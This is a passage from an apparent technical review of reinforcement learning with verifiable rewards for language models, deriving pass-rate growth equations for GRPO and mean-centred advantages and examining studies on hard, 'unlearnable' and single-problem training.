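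The number of successes needed to make a problem easy depends on how much each one raises the odds of a correct answer. Progress can be measured in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are −6.9 at a pass rate of 0.1%, −2.2 at 10% and 0 at 50%. If every mixed group doubles the odds, then with groups of 16 the average waits for successive successes are about 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 2 visits. The pass rate goes from 0.1% to above 10% in seven successes and about 127 visits, half of which come before the first success. If each mixed group raises the odds by only 10%, the same increase takes nearly 50 successes and about 700 visits, and the first wait is less than a tenth of the total.

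A first success is a turning point only if a single update changes the model a lot. The advantage formula alone doesn't determine the size of that change, which also depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and how many other problems are in the batch.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) counted the successes directly, though in a very small setting. The researchers trained tiny language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In most puzzles, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. In a few, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work, so after two failures with the key it is usually better to switch tools. The researchers controlled how often the training puzzles showed this switch, then trained the models by reinforcement learning with mean-centred advantages.

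For each starting model, they calculated the expected number of groups in the whole run with at least one attempt that switched and won. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was about 10% with 10 such groups expected, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. A lower learning rate raised the number needed two- to threefold, as expected if each success moves the log-odds by less. The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe, but it shows that a rare success can be far from enough.

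They also found that, with the same 102,400 attempts in total, nine runs in ten succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one in ten with groups of 256. The expected update per attempt would not have predicted this difference, because with mean-centred advantages it is almost independent of group size and slightly favours larger groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues argue that a second winning attempt in a group adds little because the group already points towards the right action.

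### Three growth equations

For the average course of the rise, we need an assumption about how the pass rate depends on the weights. The simplest is that a single parameter $\theta$ controls it:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p).$$

Here $\theta$ is the log-odds. The score is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for an incorrect one, so the two differ by 1. The update to $\theta$ therefore equals the multiplier in the group-standard-deviation identity, which is $\sigma^2$ for mean-centred advantages and $\sigma$ for GRPO.

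With mean-centred advantages, the average multiplier is $(1-1/G)\,p(1-p)$. Multiplying by $dp/d\theta$ gives the growth of the pass rate,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto p^2(1-p)^2.$$

In GRPO with very large groups, the average multiplier is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto \big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2}.$$

The plain logistic curve, which many people picture when they think of S-shaped growth, comes from a different kind of update. In the replicator equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, the probability of each answer grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. A correct answer has a mean-centred advantage of $1-p$, and adding up all the correct answers gives

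$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto p(1-p).$$

All three are derivations, not measurements of a language model. The first two follow from the identity and the one-parameter assumption. The three predict quite different curves. The table gives the time each takes to go from 1% to 10% and from 10% to 90%. The unit of time depends on the update rule and the learning rate, so the useful comparison is between the two times in the same row.

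| Update rule | 1% to 10% | 10% to 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred advantages | 94.9 | 26.6 | 3.6 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 37.2 | 12.7 | 2.9 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 14.4 | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| Replicator equation | 2.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

With mean-centred advantages, the pass rate takes more than three times as long to rise from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 90%. On the logistic curve, the rise from 1% to 10% takes less time than the rise from 10% to 90%. Both curves are S-shaped, but only the mean-centred one has the long plateau and steep rise required to explain sudden jumps.

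The starting pass rate matters more under some rules than others. A problem that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% takes 9.4 times as long to reach 50% with mean-centred advantages, 3.2 times as long with GRPO and very large groups, and 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation. All three equations are symmetrical, so they also predict a slow finish, with the rise from 90% to 99% taking exactly as long as the rise from 1% to 10%.

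### Why the slow start returns in small groups

At low pass rates, the equation for mean-centred advantages is close to $dp/dt \propto p^2$. One factor of $p$ comes from how often successes occur, and the other from how much each success raises the pass rate. A fixed increase in log-odds multiplies a small pass rate by a fixed factor, so the absolute gain is smaller when the pass rate is lower. Growth is therefore slower than exponential at first and faster later. Half the time to take-off passes before the pass rate doubles, which agrees with the earlier example, where half of the 127 visits came before the first success.

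GRPO partly compensates by giving rarer successes larger advantages. With a pass rate of 0.1%, an infinitely large group would give each correct answer an advantage of 31.6. But a group of 16 can't go beyond 3.87. When $Gp$ is far below 1, the expected step in $\theta$ is therefore only about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, the small-group limit derived earlier, and the growth equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto \sqrt{G-1}\;p^2,$$

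which has the same slow start as the mean-centred rule, only with a larger constant.

The table's row for groups of eight uses the exact expected step that Bay and Yearick give for finite groups. Its ratio of 2.9 is much closer to the mean-centred value than to the large-group value. The difference between groups of eight and the large-group limit widens at lower pass rates. At the same learning rate, going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 343 units of time with groups of eight, compared with 43 in the large-group limit.

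*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) measures difficulty by $\arcsin\sqrt p$ and finds that GRPO's signal is uniform on this scale except in ramps about $1/\sqrt G$ wide at either end. For small $p$, the change therefore happens near $p = 1/G$, or about 6% for groups of 16. Well below this level, a problem's success rate grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$, whichever of the two advantages a developer uses.

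This slow growth would help to explain a pattern in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), where GRPO substantially improved pass@k for $k$ from 1 to 16, but the gains shrank as $k$ increased. Improving pass@k at large $k$ depends on problems with pass rates near $1/k$, and those rates hardly change in a short run. The pattern doesn't test the growth equations, since pass@k averages over problems with many different pass rates.

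### Gradient steps and replicator steps

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, had already published the equation with the power 3/2, together with its solution. In terms of the pass rate, and with learning rate $\eta$, the solution is

$$p(t) = \frac12 + \frac{u}{2\sqrt{4+u^2}}, \qquad u = \frac{2p_0-1}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}} + \frac{\eta t}{2}.$$

The pass rate reaches one half when $u=0$, so the flip time is approximately $2/(\eta\sqrt{p_0})$ for a hard problem. A problem whose pass rate starts at exactly zero stays there, because there is never a correct answer to reinforce. A language model gives every answer some positive probability unless the sampling settings rule some words out, but the first success may take longer than any practical training run.

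In the paper's equations, ordinary gradient steps on the log-odds carry an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, so learning doesn't follow the logistic curve suggested by the paper's comparison of GRPO to natural selection and its term "replicator-style". The true replicator equation appears when each step instead maximises expected advantage minus a KL penalty for moving away from the preceding model, rather than the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such steps change the parameters more where probabilities respond weakly to them, which removes the slow start.

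Rad and colleagues also model problems with several correct and several incorrect approaches. The speed then has an additional factor, which is larger when the correct answers concentrate on one approach and smaller when they are spread over many. Under their equations, the correct approach with the highest starting probability gradually displaces the others. The rise can therefore speed up as that approach takes over, making the curve steeper than in the one-parameter version.

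Their experiments test whether accuracy rises or falls more than they test the shape of the learning curve. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 programming problems while randomly reversing some of the checker's verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by 8 percentage points with an accurate checker and barely changed when the verdicts were uninformative. When wrong programs were more likely to pass than right ones, accuracy fell almost to zero. All three growth equations would predict this pattern.

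Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, start from the penalised updates and obtain the general form

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,w(p),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $w(p)$ is the weight that the training rule gives a problem. Mean-centred advantages have $w=1$ and produce the plain logistic. GRPO has $w = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the pass rate grows as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the early stretch is shorter still, about a quarter of the time from 10% to 90%.

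But this assumes infinitely large groups, which always contain correct answers. According to Heckel and colleagues, most of the compute at low pass rates goes into sampling until a success appears. They therefore weight each moment of training by $1/p$, the expected number of samples per success. With mean-centred advantages, growth at low pass rates is then again proportional to $p^2$, and going from 1% to 10% takes seven times as long as going from 10% to 90%. Accounting for sampling thus brings back the slow start, which occurs whenever each success can change the log-odds by only a limited amount and successes arrive in proportion to $p$.

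A more general analysis by Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, dispenses with the single parameter. They consider an update of size $\eta$ in any direction, and define the alignment $\Delta\mu$ as the component of the contrast between correct and incorrect answers that lies along that direction. The change in log-odds is then $\eta\,\Delta\mu$, apart from an error of order $\eta^2$. If the pass rate starts above zero and the steps are small enough, after $K$ updates it is at least

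$$\frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,e^{-M/2}},$$

where $M$ is the sum of all the positive contributions $\eta\,\Delta\mu$ so far.

This bound is a logistic function of accumulated useful progress, $M$, not of training steps. If a hard problem produces small updates at first, $M$ grows slowly and the curve against training steps has a long flat start. If $M$ stops growing, the pass rate can stall below 100%. Suk and Duan also construct a case in which every update points in a helpful direction but is too large, and the pass rate falls to zero. They suggest that milder overshooting is one reason GRPO runs sometimes level off below perfect accuracy, since dividing by the standard deviation leaves the updates too large as the pass rate approaches 100%.

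Inertia could also produce a slow start. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) models the average reward as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring in thick oil, which takes time to gather speed. The resulting curve fitted the rewards of three models with $R^2$ of at least 0.91. The theory predicts that group size does not affect the average course of training, and runs at two group sizes were consistent with this. But for problems with pass rates well below $1/G$, the growth equations predict that group size greatly affects the number of steps. The two accounts may apply to different conditions, because the oscillator runs used grade-school problems, many of which such models can already solve some of the time. However, momentum in a typical optimiser averages over only about ten steps, which seems too short to explain a plateau of several hundred.

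### Mroueh's recursion

Mroueh replaces small gradient steps with a sequence of complete optimisations. In each round, the program measures the pass rate of the latest model and uses it to set the advantages. It then finds the model that maximises expected advantage minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original reference model. The solution has a simple form in log-odds. If $p_n$ is the pass rate after round $n$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that of the reference model, then

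$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The last term is always positive, so every round ends with a pass rate above the reference model's. Any fixed point, a pass rate that the recursion leaves unchanged, is therefore also above the reference model's. Mroueh calls this success amplification. It requires the reference model's pass rate to be above zero. If that rate is zero, the reference log-odds are minus infinity, so adding a finite term changes nothing and the pass rate stays at zero.

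The recursion doesn't guarantee steady improvement or even convergence. For example, with a reference pass rate of 0.1%, $\beta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, successive rounds give pass rates of about 35%, 0.15%, 14%, 0.18% and 10%. A low pass rate leads to very large advantages, which raise the pass rate sharply. The higher pass rate makes the next advantages small, and the penalty then pulls the model almost all the way back to the reference. Smaller values of $\beta$ usually produce fast convergence, often to a pass rate near 100%.

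The recursion shows hardly any plateau, even for very hard problems, because it uses the exact pass rate. A rare success then gets a very large advantage, well above the limit of $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a real group. Each round also represents a full optimisation, not one training step. The recursion can therefore indicate where training might end up under a KL penalty, but not how long the pass rate on a hard problem stays flat.

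Mroueh compared the theory with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on GSM8K with $\beta = 0.1$. Average accuracy on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the training data. Accuracy rose quickly towards 100% on some questions, went up and down on others, and barely changed on those that started at zero. The last result agrees with the theory, but average accuracy was far lower than the theory predicts. In the theory, each round adds at least about 20 to the log-odds at this $\beta$, enough to take any question from a pass rate of one in ten thousand to practically 100%. Mroueh attributes the gap to errors in sampling and optimisation. The recursion also assumes a separate, perfect optimisation for every question, whereas the model was tested on questions it hadn't trained on.

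### A simulated run and its limits

The growth equations all describe average behavior, but training takes discrete steps using random groups of answers. To check whether this difference matters, Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own one-parameter model. They drew the starting pass rates from the Big-Math data and trained for 150 steps, sampling a new group of eight answers for every problem at each step.

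The share of zero-advantage groups closely matched $p^G+(1-p)^G$ averaged over the current pass rates ($R^2 = 0.999$), and it rose towards 1 as the model came close to mastering the problems. On the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start, the mean pass rate reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with mean-centred advantages. A version that resampled until each group had both correct and incorrect answers was faster than either, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

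The equations predict this ranking. The gap between 0.99 and 0.88 is less informative, because at the same learning rate GRPO takes steps two to three times as large at every pass rate in this model. A higher learning rate would let the mean-centred rule close at least part of the gap. The simulation confirms that the algebra holds under random sampling, but it can't test the assumptions that one parameter controls each problem and that problems don't affect one another, because Bay and Yearick built both into it.

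In real models, training on other problems can lengthen the wait for a first correct answer. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the key usually worked, so most rewarded attempts used it. When switching to the hammer was very rare at the start, training reduced its probability by between a quarter and a half. A hard problem trained in isolation has a constant pass rate until its first success, but here the chance of that success was shrinking. Training on other problems can also help. In one run, after practising switching tools on other rules, the model learned to switch for a rule where it had never tried the alternative tool during training.

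The one-parameter model also assumes that making correct answers more likely makes incorrect ones less likely. This must be true of their total probabilities, but not necessarily of particular answers. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tracked the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned to a set of correct and incorrect programs, when fewer than 2% of rollouts succeeded. During GRPO training, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.020 for correct programs and by 0.066 for incorrect ones. Both can rise if the model shifts probability away from answers outside the set. Pass@64 barely changed, from 21.2% to 21.4%. The paper attributes these results to successes being too rare for training to distinguish what makes a program correct from what correct and incorrect programs have in common.

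A model can also lose progress it has made on a problem. *ROSS* (2026) follows one hard mathematics problem on which the model gave 1, 3, 2, 0 and 0 correct answers out of eight at steps 2, 42, 67, 86 and 109. If the pass rate had stayed constant at 15%, the average over all 40 attempts, the last sixteen attempts would still all fail about 7% of the time, so the decline could be chance. It could equally be the effect of training on the rest of the dataset, which a theoretical model of one isolated problem leaves out.

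## What individual problems do in real training runs

The theory predicts that a hard problem will go through a string of failures, a first success, slow growth in its pass rate, and then a steep rise to reliable success. Checking this means following single problems through a run, which is harder than following the average. With 1,000 problems and eight rollouts each, the average reward uses 8,000 rollouts, but each problem's pass rate is estimated from only eight. That estimate can only be a multiple of 1/8, and its standard error is about 18 percentage points when the true pass rate is near one half.

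### Problems gained and lost between two tests

Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 1,024 mathematics problems for ten consecutive steps, with a group of eight answers per problem. They counted a problem as solved if the model succeeded in any of 64 attempts. The first step had the most changes from unsolved to solved, so they restarted training from that point several times. The restarts had the same weights, data order and settings, and differed only in the random sampling of answers.

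In one set of restarts, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In another, the averages were 118 and 103. So the net gains were only 4 and 15 problems out of 1,024, even though Zhu and colleagues had picked the step where the most problems were becoming solved.

Chance alone could produce numbers like these. If a problem has a constant pass rate $p$, the probability that all 64 attempts in a test fail is $q=(1-p)^{64}$. The probability of failing one test and passing the next is $q(1-q)$, the same as the probability of passing the first and failing the second. Without learning, the expected number of changes is therefore the same in both directions. Changes are most likely at a pass rate of 1.1%, where a problem's label differs between two tests half the time.

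If the pass rates of 1,024 problems were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, about 94 problems would go from unsolved to solved between two tests of an unchanged model, and about 94 would go from solved to unsolved. The actual distribution may differ, but an ordinary one could produce most of the changes that Zhu and colleagues counted. Real forgetting could also contribute. Testing the unchanged model twice would show how many changes to expect from chance.

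A smaller experiment with programming problems had a similar result. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 problems for five steps, again with groups of eight. Over the first three transitions between steps, 58 problems with no correct rollout gained at least one. But the number with none grew from 153 to 163, so 68 problems must have lost all their correct rollouts.

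The model showed more sign of progress on problems outside the training set. On Math-Beyond, a set of very hard mathematics problems, an average of 12 out of 134 unsolved problems became solved in the first set of restarts, while about 5 became unsolved. In the second set, the averages were about 8 and 5. These differences suggest a small real gain, but it can't come from reinforcing correct answers to the same problems, because the model hadn't trained on them.

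Longer training can reduce the number of problems a model solves, even when it gets many attempts at each. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through about 7,500 MATH problems. After each pass, they gave it 256 attempts at each problem in separate test sets. Early in training, the model solved some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts at the start. Later, it failed all 256 attempts at a larger number of problems that it had previously solved at least once.

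Averaged over the OlympiadBench and MinervaMath test sets, pass@256 fell from 75.2% after the fifth pass to 70.6% after the twentieth, while pass@1 hardly changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall in pass@256, because it would make about as many problems look newly solvable as newly unsolvable. But it could explain some of the individual gains. A problem with a pass rate of 0.3% fails all 256 attempts 46% of the time, and a second test would often solve it, making it look newly solvable.

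In the same run, many training problems ended up close to reliably solved. The share of groups with seven or eight correct rollouts out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on a separate set of 500 MATH problems stayed at about 72%, so part of the late improvement was specific to the training problems. The run doesn't test the role of zero-advantage groups, because its rewards were +1 and −1 with no comparison within the group, so even a group of eight failures changed the weights.

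### Early uncertainty in wrong answers

If the model is close to solving some hard problems, its wrong answers to them might differ from its wrong answers to problems that stay unsolved. Zhu and colleagues looked for a difference in the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy of its probabilities for the 20 most likely next tokens, $H=-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$. The quantity $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of choices. Their measure is the average of $e^H$ over the first fifth of an answer divided by its average over the whole answer.

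Wrong answers to problems that the model soon solved tended to have higher values, meaning that more of the uncertainty came near the beginning, where the model chooses an approach. In the programming experiment, a similar measure covering the first half of the answer ranked a problem about to have a correct rollout above one that wasn't 61% of the time (95% interval 53% to 68%), compared with 50% for random guessing. The first half gave the clearest separation of the three windows the researchers tried.

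The measure may only reflect differences in current pass rates. A problem with a 3% pass rate is much more likely to have a success in the next test than one with 0.1%, even if neither is improving. Showing that early uncertainty predicts an approaching jump would require comparing problems with the same current pass rate.

Zhu and colleagues used the measure to build a training method, Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO). Mixed groups get the usual GRPO advantages. In an all-wrong group, NAPO rescales the uncertainty scores to run from 0 to 1 and uses the negative of each score as the advantage, so the answer with the most early uncertainty gets −1 and the one with the least gets 0. This is meant to push hardest against failures where the model still has plausible alternatives.

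NAPO's gains over GRPO were largest on AIME, an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 80.0% of the 2024 problems after training with NAPO and 70.0% after training with GRPO, a difference of three problems. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 53.3% and 46.7%, a difference of two. On Math-Beyond, the model scored 35.9% with NAPO and 33.7% with GRPO, both below the 39.8% it had scored before training with either method.

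With one attempt per problem, NAPO was slightly better than GRPO on AIME 2024 and slightly worse on AIME 2025. It beat a version that gave every answer in an all-wrong group the same advantage of −0.1, but the training runs were not repeated. With a Llama model, NAPO's pass@256 was higher than GRPO's on AIME 2024 (37.8% versus 33.3%) but lower on AIME 2025 (13.3% versus 20.0%).

NAPO also solved more test problems at least once in the first 50 steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a running count of solved problems never falls and would keep rising even if the model stopped learning, as repeated tests turned up lucky successes. NAPO may well help a model find correct answers sooner, but this count doesn't measure whether the model can find them again.

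### Correct answers without improvement

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) report many exceptions to the simple account that a model should get better at a problem once it has sampled correct answers to it. They called a problem hard if the starting model solved it less than 10% of the time. They called a hard problem unlearnable if at least one rollout was correct during training but the final model still solved it less than 10% of the time, estimated from 32 attempts.

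Each of three models was trained three times. A problem counted as unlearnable or learnable only if it had that label in all three runs. The table gives percentages of the hard problems.

| Label | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| Learnable | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| No correct rollout in at least one run | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |

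The columns don't add up to 100% because some problems had different labels in different runs.

The existence of an unlearnable group is unsurprising, because the group is defined by a low pass rate at the end of training, and any run of limited length will leave some problems unsolved. If a problem's pass rate $p$ initially grows at a rate roughly proportional to $p^2$, problems that start at 1% should take far longer than those that start at 8%. Chen, He and Zhao's experiments, which tried to make the unlearnable problems improve, are more informative than the group's existence.

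The first experiment used the same number of correct answers for every problem. The program sampled 32 rollouts for each problem and chose one correct and seven incorrect ones for the update. If no rollouts were correct, it reused a correct one from earlier in the run, at most twice. Every group in the update therefore had the same set of advantages. This slowed progress on the learnable problems, but the unlearnable ones still lagged behind.

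By the group-standard-deviation identity, equal numbers of correct answers give equal multipliers, so the remaining differences must come from the contrast between correct and incorrect answers and from how much the resulting change in the weights raises the pass rate. Different starting pass rates would also leave part of the gap even if both groups made equal progress in log-odds, because doubling the odds raises a pass rate of 1% to about 2%, but raises 8% to about 15%.

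A low starting point explains the results of other experiments less well. Training the half-billion-parameter model on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64, didn't meaningfully improve the average reward. Looser clipping and removing the KL penalty didn't help either. Correct answers to these problems were about as probable under the starting model as correct answers to other problems, and clipping affected all the groups to a similar extent.

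Training the model directly to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model improved its performance on the easy and learnable problems but not on the unlearnable ones. Imitation doesn't require the model to find a correct answer first, so a shortage of successes can't fully explain why it doesn't learn those problems.

Chen, He and Zhao suggest that the model represents the unlearnable problems poorly and often reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. A language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the reasoning in correct answers from 0 to 5 and gave lower scores on these problems. One problem asks for the volume of the region where $|x+y+z|+|x+y-z|\le 8$ and no coordinate is negative. The model described the region as a square, calculated an area of 256 and multiplied by 1/8 to get 32. The answer is right, but the calculation is unrelated to the region. Reinforcing this solution might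 help the model remember 32 but is unlikely to help it find another volume.

Training on related problems didn't make the unlearnable ones learnable. GPT-5 wrote five similar problems for each unlearnable one and broke the originals into simpler parts. The model learned the simpler parts faster than it had learned the original learnable problems, but its success on the unlearnable problems rose only slightly, after about 60 steps. By then, pass@16 on other test problems had been falling for some time, which suggests that the slight rise came from memorisation.

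When training continued for longer, reward on some of the supposedly unlearnable problems rose suddenly after a long wait, as predicted. Accuracy on the validation set fell at the same time, so the model had probably memorised answers at the expense of other abilities. A sharp rise in the pass rate on a training problem therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has learned a method.

### Slow learning and unstable labels

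Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment with the half-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the unlearnable problems do improve. They used the original lists of problems and fitted a straight line to each problem's rewards over 120 steps. In their main run, the average reward per 100 steps rose by 0.042 on unlearnable problems (95% interval 0.026 to 0.059), 0.112 on learnable problems and 0.380 on easy ones. The slope for unlearnable problems was positive in all five runs.

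In a separate test with 256 attempts per problem before and after training, the problems labeled "unlearnable" improved by 12 to 13 percentage points, so that label is too strong for these runs. The gains are much larger than the fitted slopes would suggest. A quick early rise followed by slower progress could explain the difference, as could different sampling settings.

Chakma and colleagues considered whether unlearnable problems improve slowly because they get fewer useful updates. These problems averaged 2.14 mixed groups per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable problems and 5.26 for easy ones. However, 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't slow the unlearnable problems' improvement either, since it enlarged their updates by 17% relative to those on easy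 problems.

A low pass rate slows learning both by making mixed groups rarer and by reducing how much a given change in log-odds adds to the pass rate. About 32% of groups were mixed for unlearnable problems and 47% for learnable ones, which correspond to pass rates of roughly 4.7% and 7.6%. At those rates, the growth equation for GRPO with groups of eight predicts that the learnable problems would improve 2.4 times as fast. Averaged over the five runs, the measured ratio was 3.4.

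This comparison is rough because each category contains a range of pass rates, and because the mixed groups come from the whole run, so the 7.6% already includes some of the learnable problems' improvement. But it suggests that much of the difference in speed in these short runs can be explained without any special defect in the unlearnable problems. It doesn't explain why training with groups of 64 and imitation of correct solutions failed in the original experiments. Those runs also allowed answers of up to 5,120 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the reanalysis, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

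The lists are also unreliable. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement between two lists by dividing the number of problems on both by the number on at least one. When they modelled two independent tests of the same model, with a threshold of 10%, the expected agreement was as follows.

| Rollouts per problem in each test | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
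| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |
| 2,111 (projected) | 0.95 |

If two lists of equal length have an agreement of 0.63, each contains about 77% of the problems on the other. That may be good enough for choosing training data, but it is a weak basis for claims about individual problems. The researchers predicted agreements of 0.81 for 40 rollouts and 0.84 for 64, then measured 0.85 and 0.87. The exact numbers depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so they would differ for another model or dataset.

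Most of the disagreement between training runs came from sampling. With 32 rollouts per problem, agreement was 0.80 between two tests of the same model and 0.75 between tests of separately trained models. Retesting the same model therefore produced about four fifths as much disagreement as comparing models from different runs.

Requiring the same label in every run removes hard problems near the threshold, because they are likely to land on the wrong side at least once. As the number of runs grows, only problems with pass rates very close to zero remain, and the other part of the definition then removes those that never had a correct rollout. With five runs, the published rule left 74 problems, while changing only how it combined the evidence about correct rollouts left 228. Pooling all the rollouts into one estimate works better. With 128 rollouts per problem, pooling gave an agreement of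 0.88, compared with 0.79 for splitting them into four sets of 32 and requiring the same label in each.

The choice of list made little difference to average performance in these runs. Chakma and colleagues left out 404 of the 1,023 training problems that at least one run had flagged as hard. Accuracy on 500 test problems was 31.0%, compared with 31.4% when they trained on everything, a difference within the margin of error. The hard problems may matter more in a longer run.

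### Gradient similarity between problems

To see whether training on one problem is likely to help with another, researchers can compare gradients. For each problem, they average the gradients from its correct rollouts to get a vector $g$. The cosine similarity of problems $i$ and $j$ is

$$\cos(g_i,g_j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}.$$

A positive value means a small step towards correct answers on one problem also makes the sampled correct answers to the other more likely. A value near zero means the step barely changes their likelihood.

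Chen, He and Zhao found that easy problems had very similar gradients, while the gradients of unlearnable problems differed from each other and from those of the rest of the training set. Even new problems written with almost the same structure as the unlearnable ones often had quite different gradients. This would explain why training on other problems didn't help the model solve the unlearnable ones.

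However, noise lowers the measured similarity, and the noise is worse when there are few correct rollouts. Suppose the gradient from one rollout is the problem's true average gradient $\mu$ plus random noise with total variance $V$. If two problems have equally long average gradients and $K$ correct rollouts each, their measured similarity is approximately

$$\cos(\mu_i,\mu_j)\;\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+V/K}.$$

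When $K$ is small, two problems with identical true gradients can look almost unrelated. In the data Chakma and colleagues collected, the median easy problem had 65 correct rollouts and the median unlearnable one had 8. For one set of easy problems, the average similarity was 0.33 when the researchers used all the correct rollouts but 0.06 when they used four per problem.

Easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to one another as unlearnable problems were. When the comparison used 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% interval 1.26 to 1.88), so a real difference remained. But only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct rollouts to be included, and these were the easier of the 71.

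The same effect complicates another result from Chen, He and Zhao. They compared a Llama model with two versions that other researchers had trained further on 20 billion tokens of text. Hard problems had more similar gradients in the further-trained versions. Better representations could explain this, but so could a higher success rate, which would give more correct rollouts and so less noisy gradients. The comparison was also made before any reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that the further-trained versions would learn the hard problems faster.

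### Training on a single problem

Training on one problem removes the influence of the others and supplies far more rollouts of it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a short algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 per step.

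The correct answer is about 12.7, but the dataset lists it as 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. By step 100, close to 100% of its answers matched the dataset's. In a run on 1,209 problems, the same model's training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps.

This confirms that reinforcement can make a fairly rare answer almost certain. It doesn't test the long plateau, because there was no wait for a first success. At a pass rate of 6.3%, about 40% of groups are mixed, so the first step would already have had around 50 mixed groups. The first 100 steps also included more than 100,000 rollouts for this one problem, which would take 6,400 visits in an ordinary run with 16 rollouts per visit.

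Changing which answer earned the reward tested more directly whether a first success is needed. As the theory predicts, the model still learned to produce the rewarded answer when it was 4, a wrong answer that the starting model sometimes gave, but not when it was 929725, an arbitrary number.

Accuracy on other problems was less closely tied to the reward. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, the model scored 36.0% before training and 74.8% after training with 12.8 as the answer. Training with 929725 as the answer still raised the score to 64.4%, and an entropy bonus with no reward for correct answers raised it to 63.4%. Some of the improvement came from presenting answers in the expected format. A problem can therefore become solvable during training for reasons unrelated to a first correct rollout on it.

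After the success rate on the sail problem approached 100%, almost every group would have had zero advantage. Average accuracy on six test sets still rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. Without the entropy bonus, accuracy improved little after step 150, which fits the point that other terms in the update can keep changing the model when rewards no longer do. Much later in the run, the model still had a high pass rate on the sail problem, but its answers mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. Its answers to test problems remained readable.

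Training runs on single problems suggest that hard problems require larger changes to the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares runs on one easy, one medium and one hard problem. All three reached a high reward, but the run on the hard problem did so only with a much larger KL divergence from the starting model. The paper interprets this as a possible sign of shortcuts or accidental successes.

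Some of the extra divergence is unavoidable, though. To raise a problem's pass rate from $p_0$ to $p$, the model's answers to that problem must diverge from the original ones by at least

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, this minimum approaches $\ln(1/p_0)$, which is 0.7 for a problem that starts at 50% and 4.6 for one that starts at 1%. A model would therefore have to change more to learn the harder problem, even if it learned by sound reasoning. The flawed answers, which include missing steps and misread questions, are better evidence of shortcuts than the size of the divergence.

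### How many rollouts would show the curve

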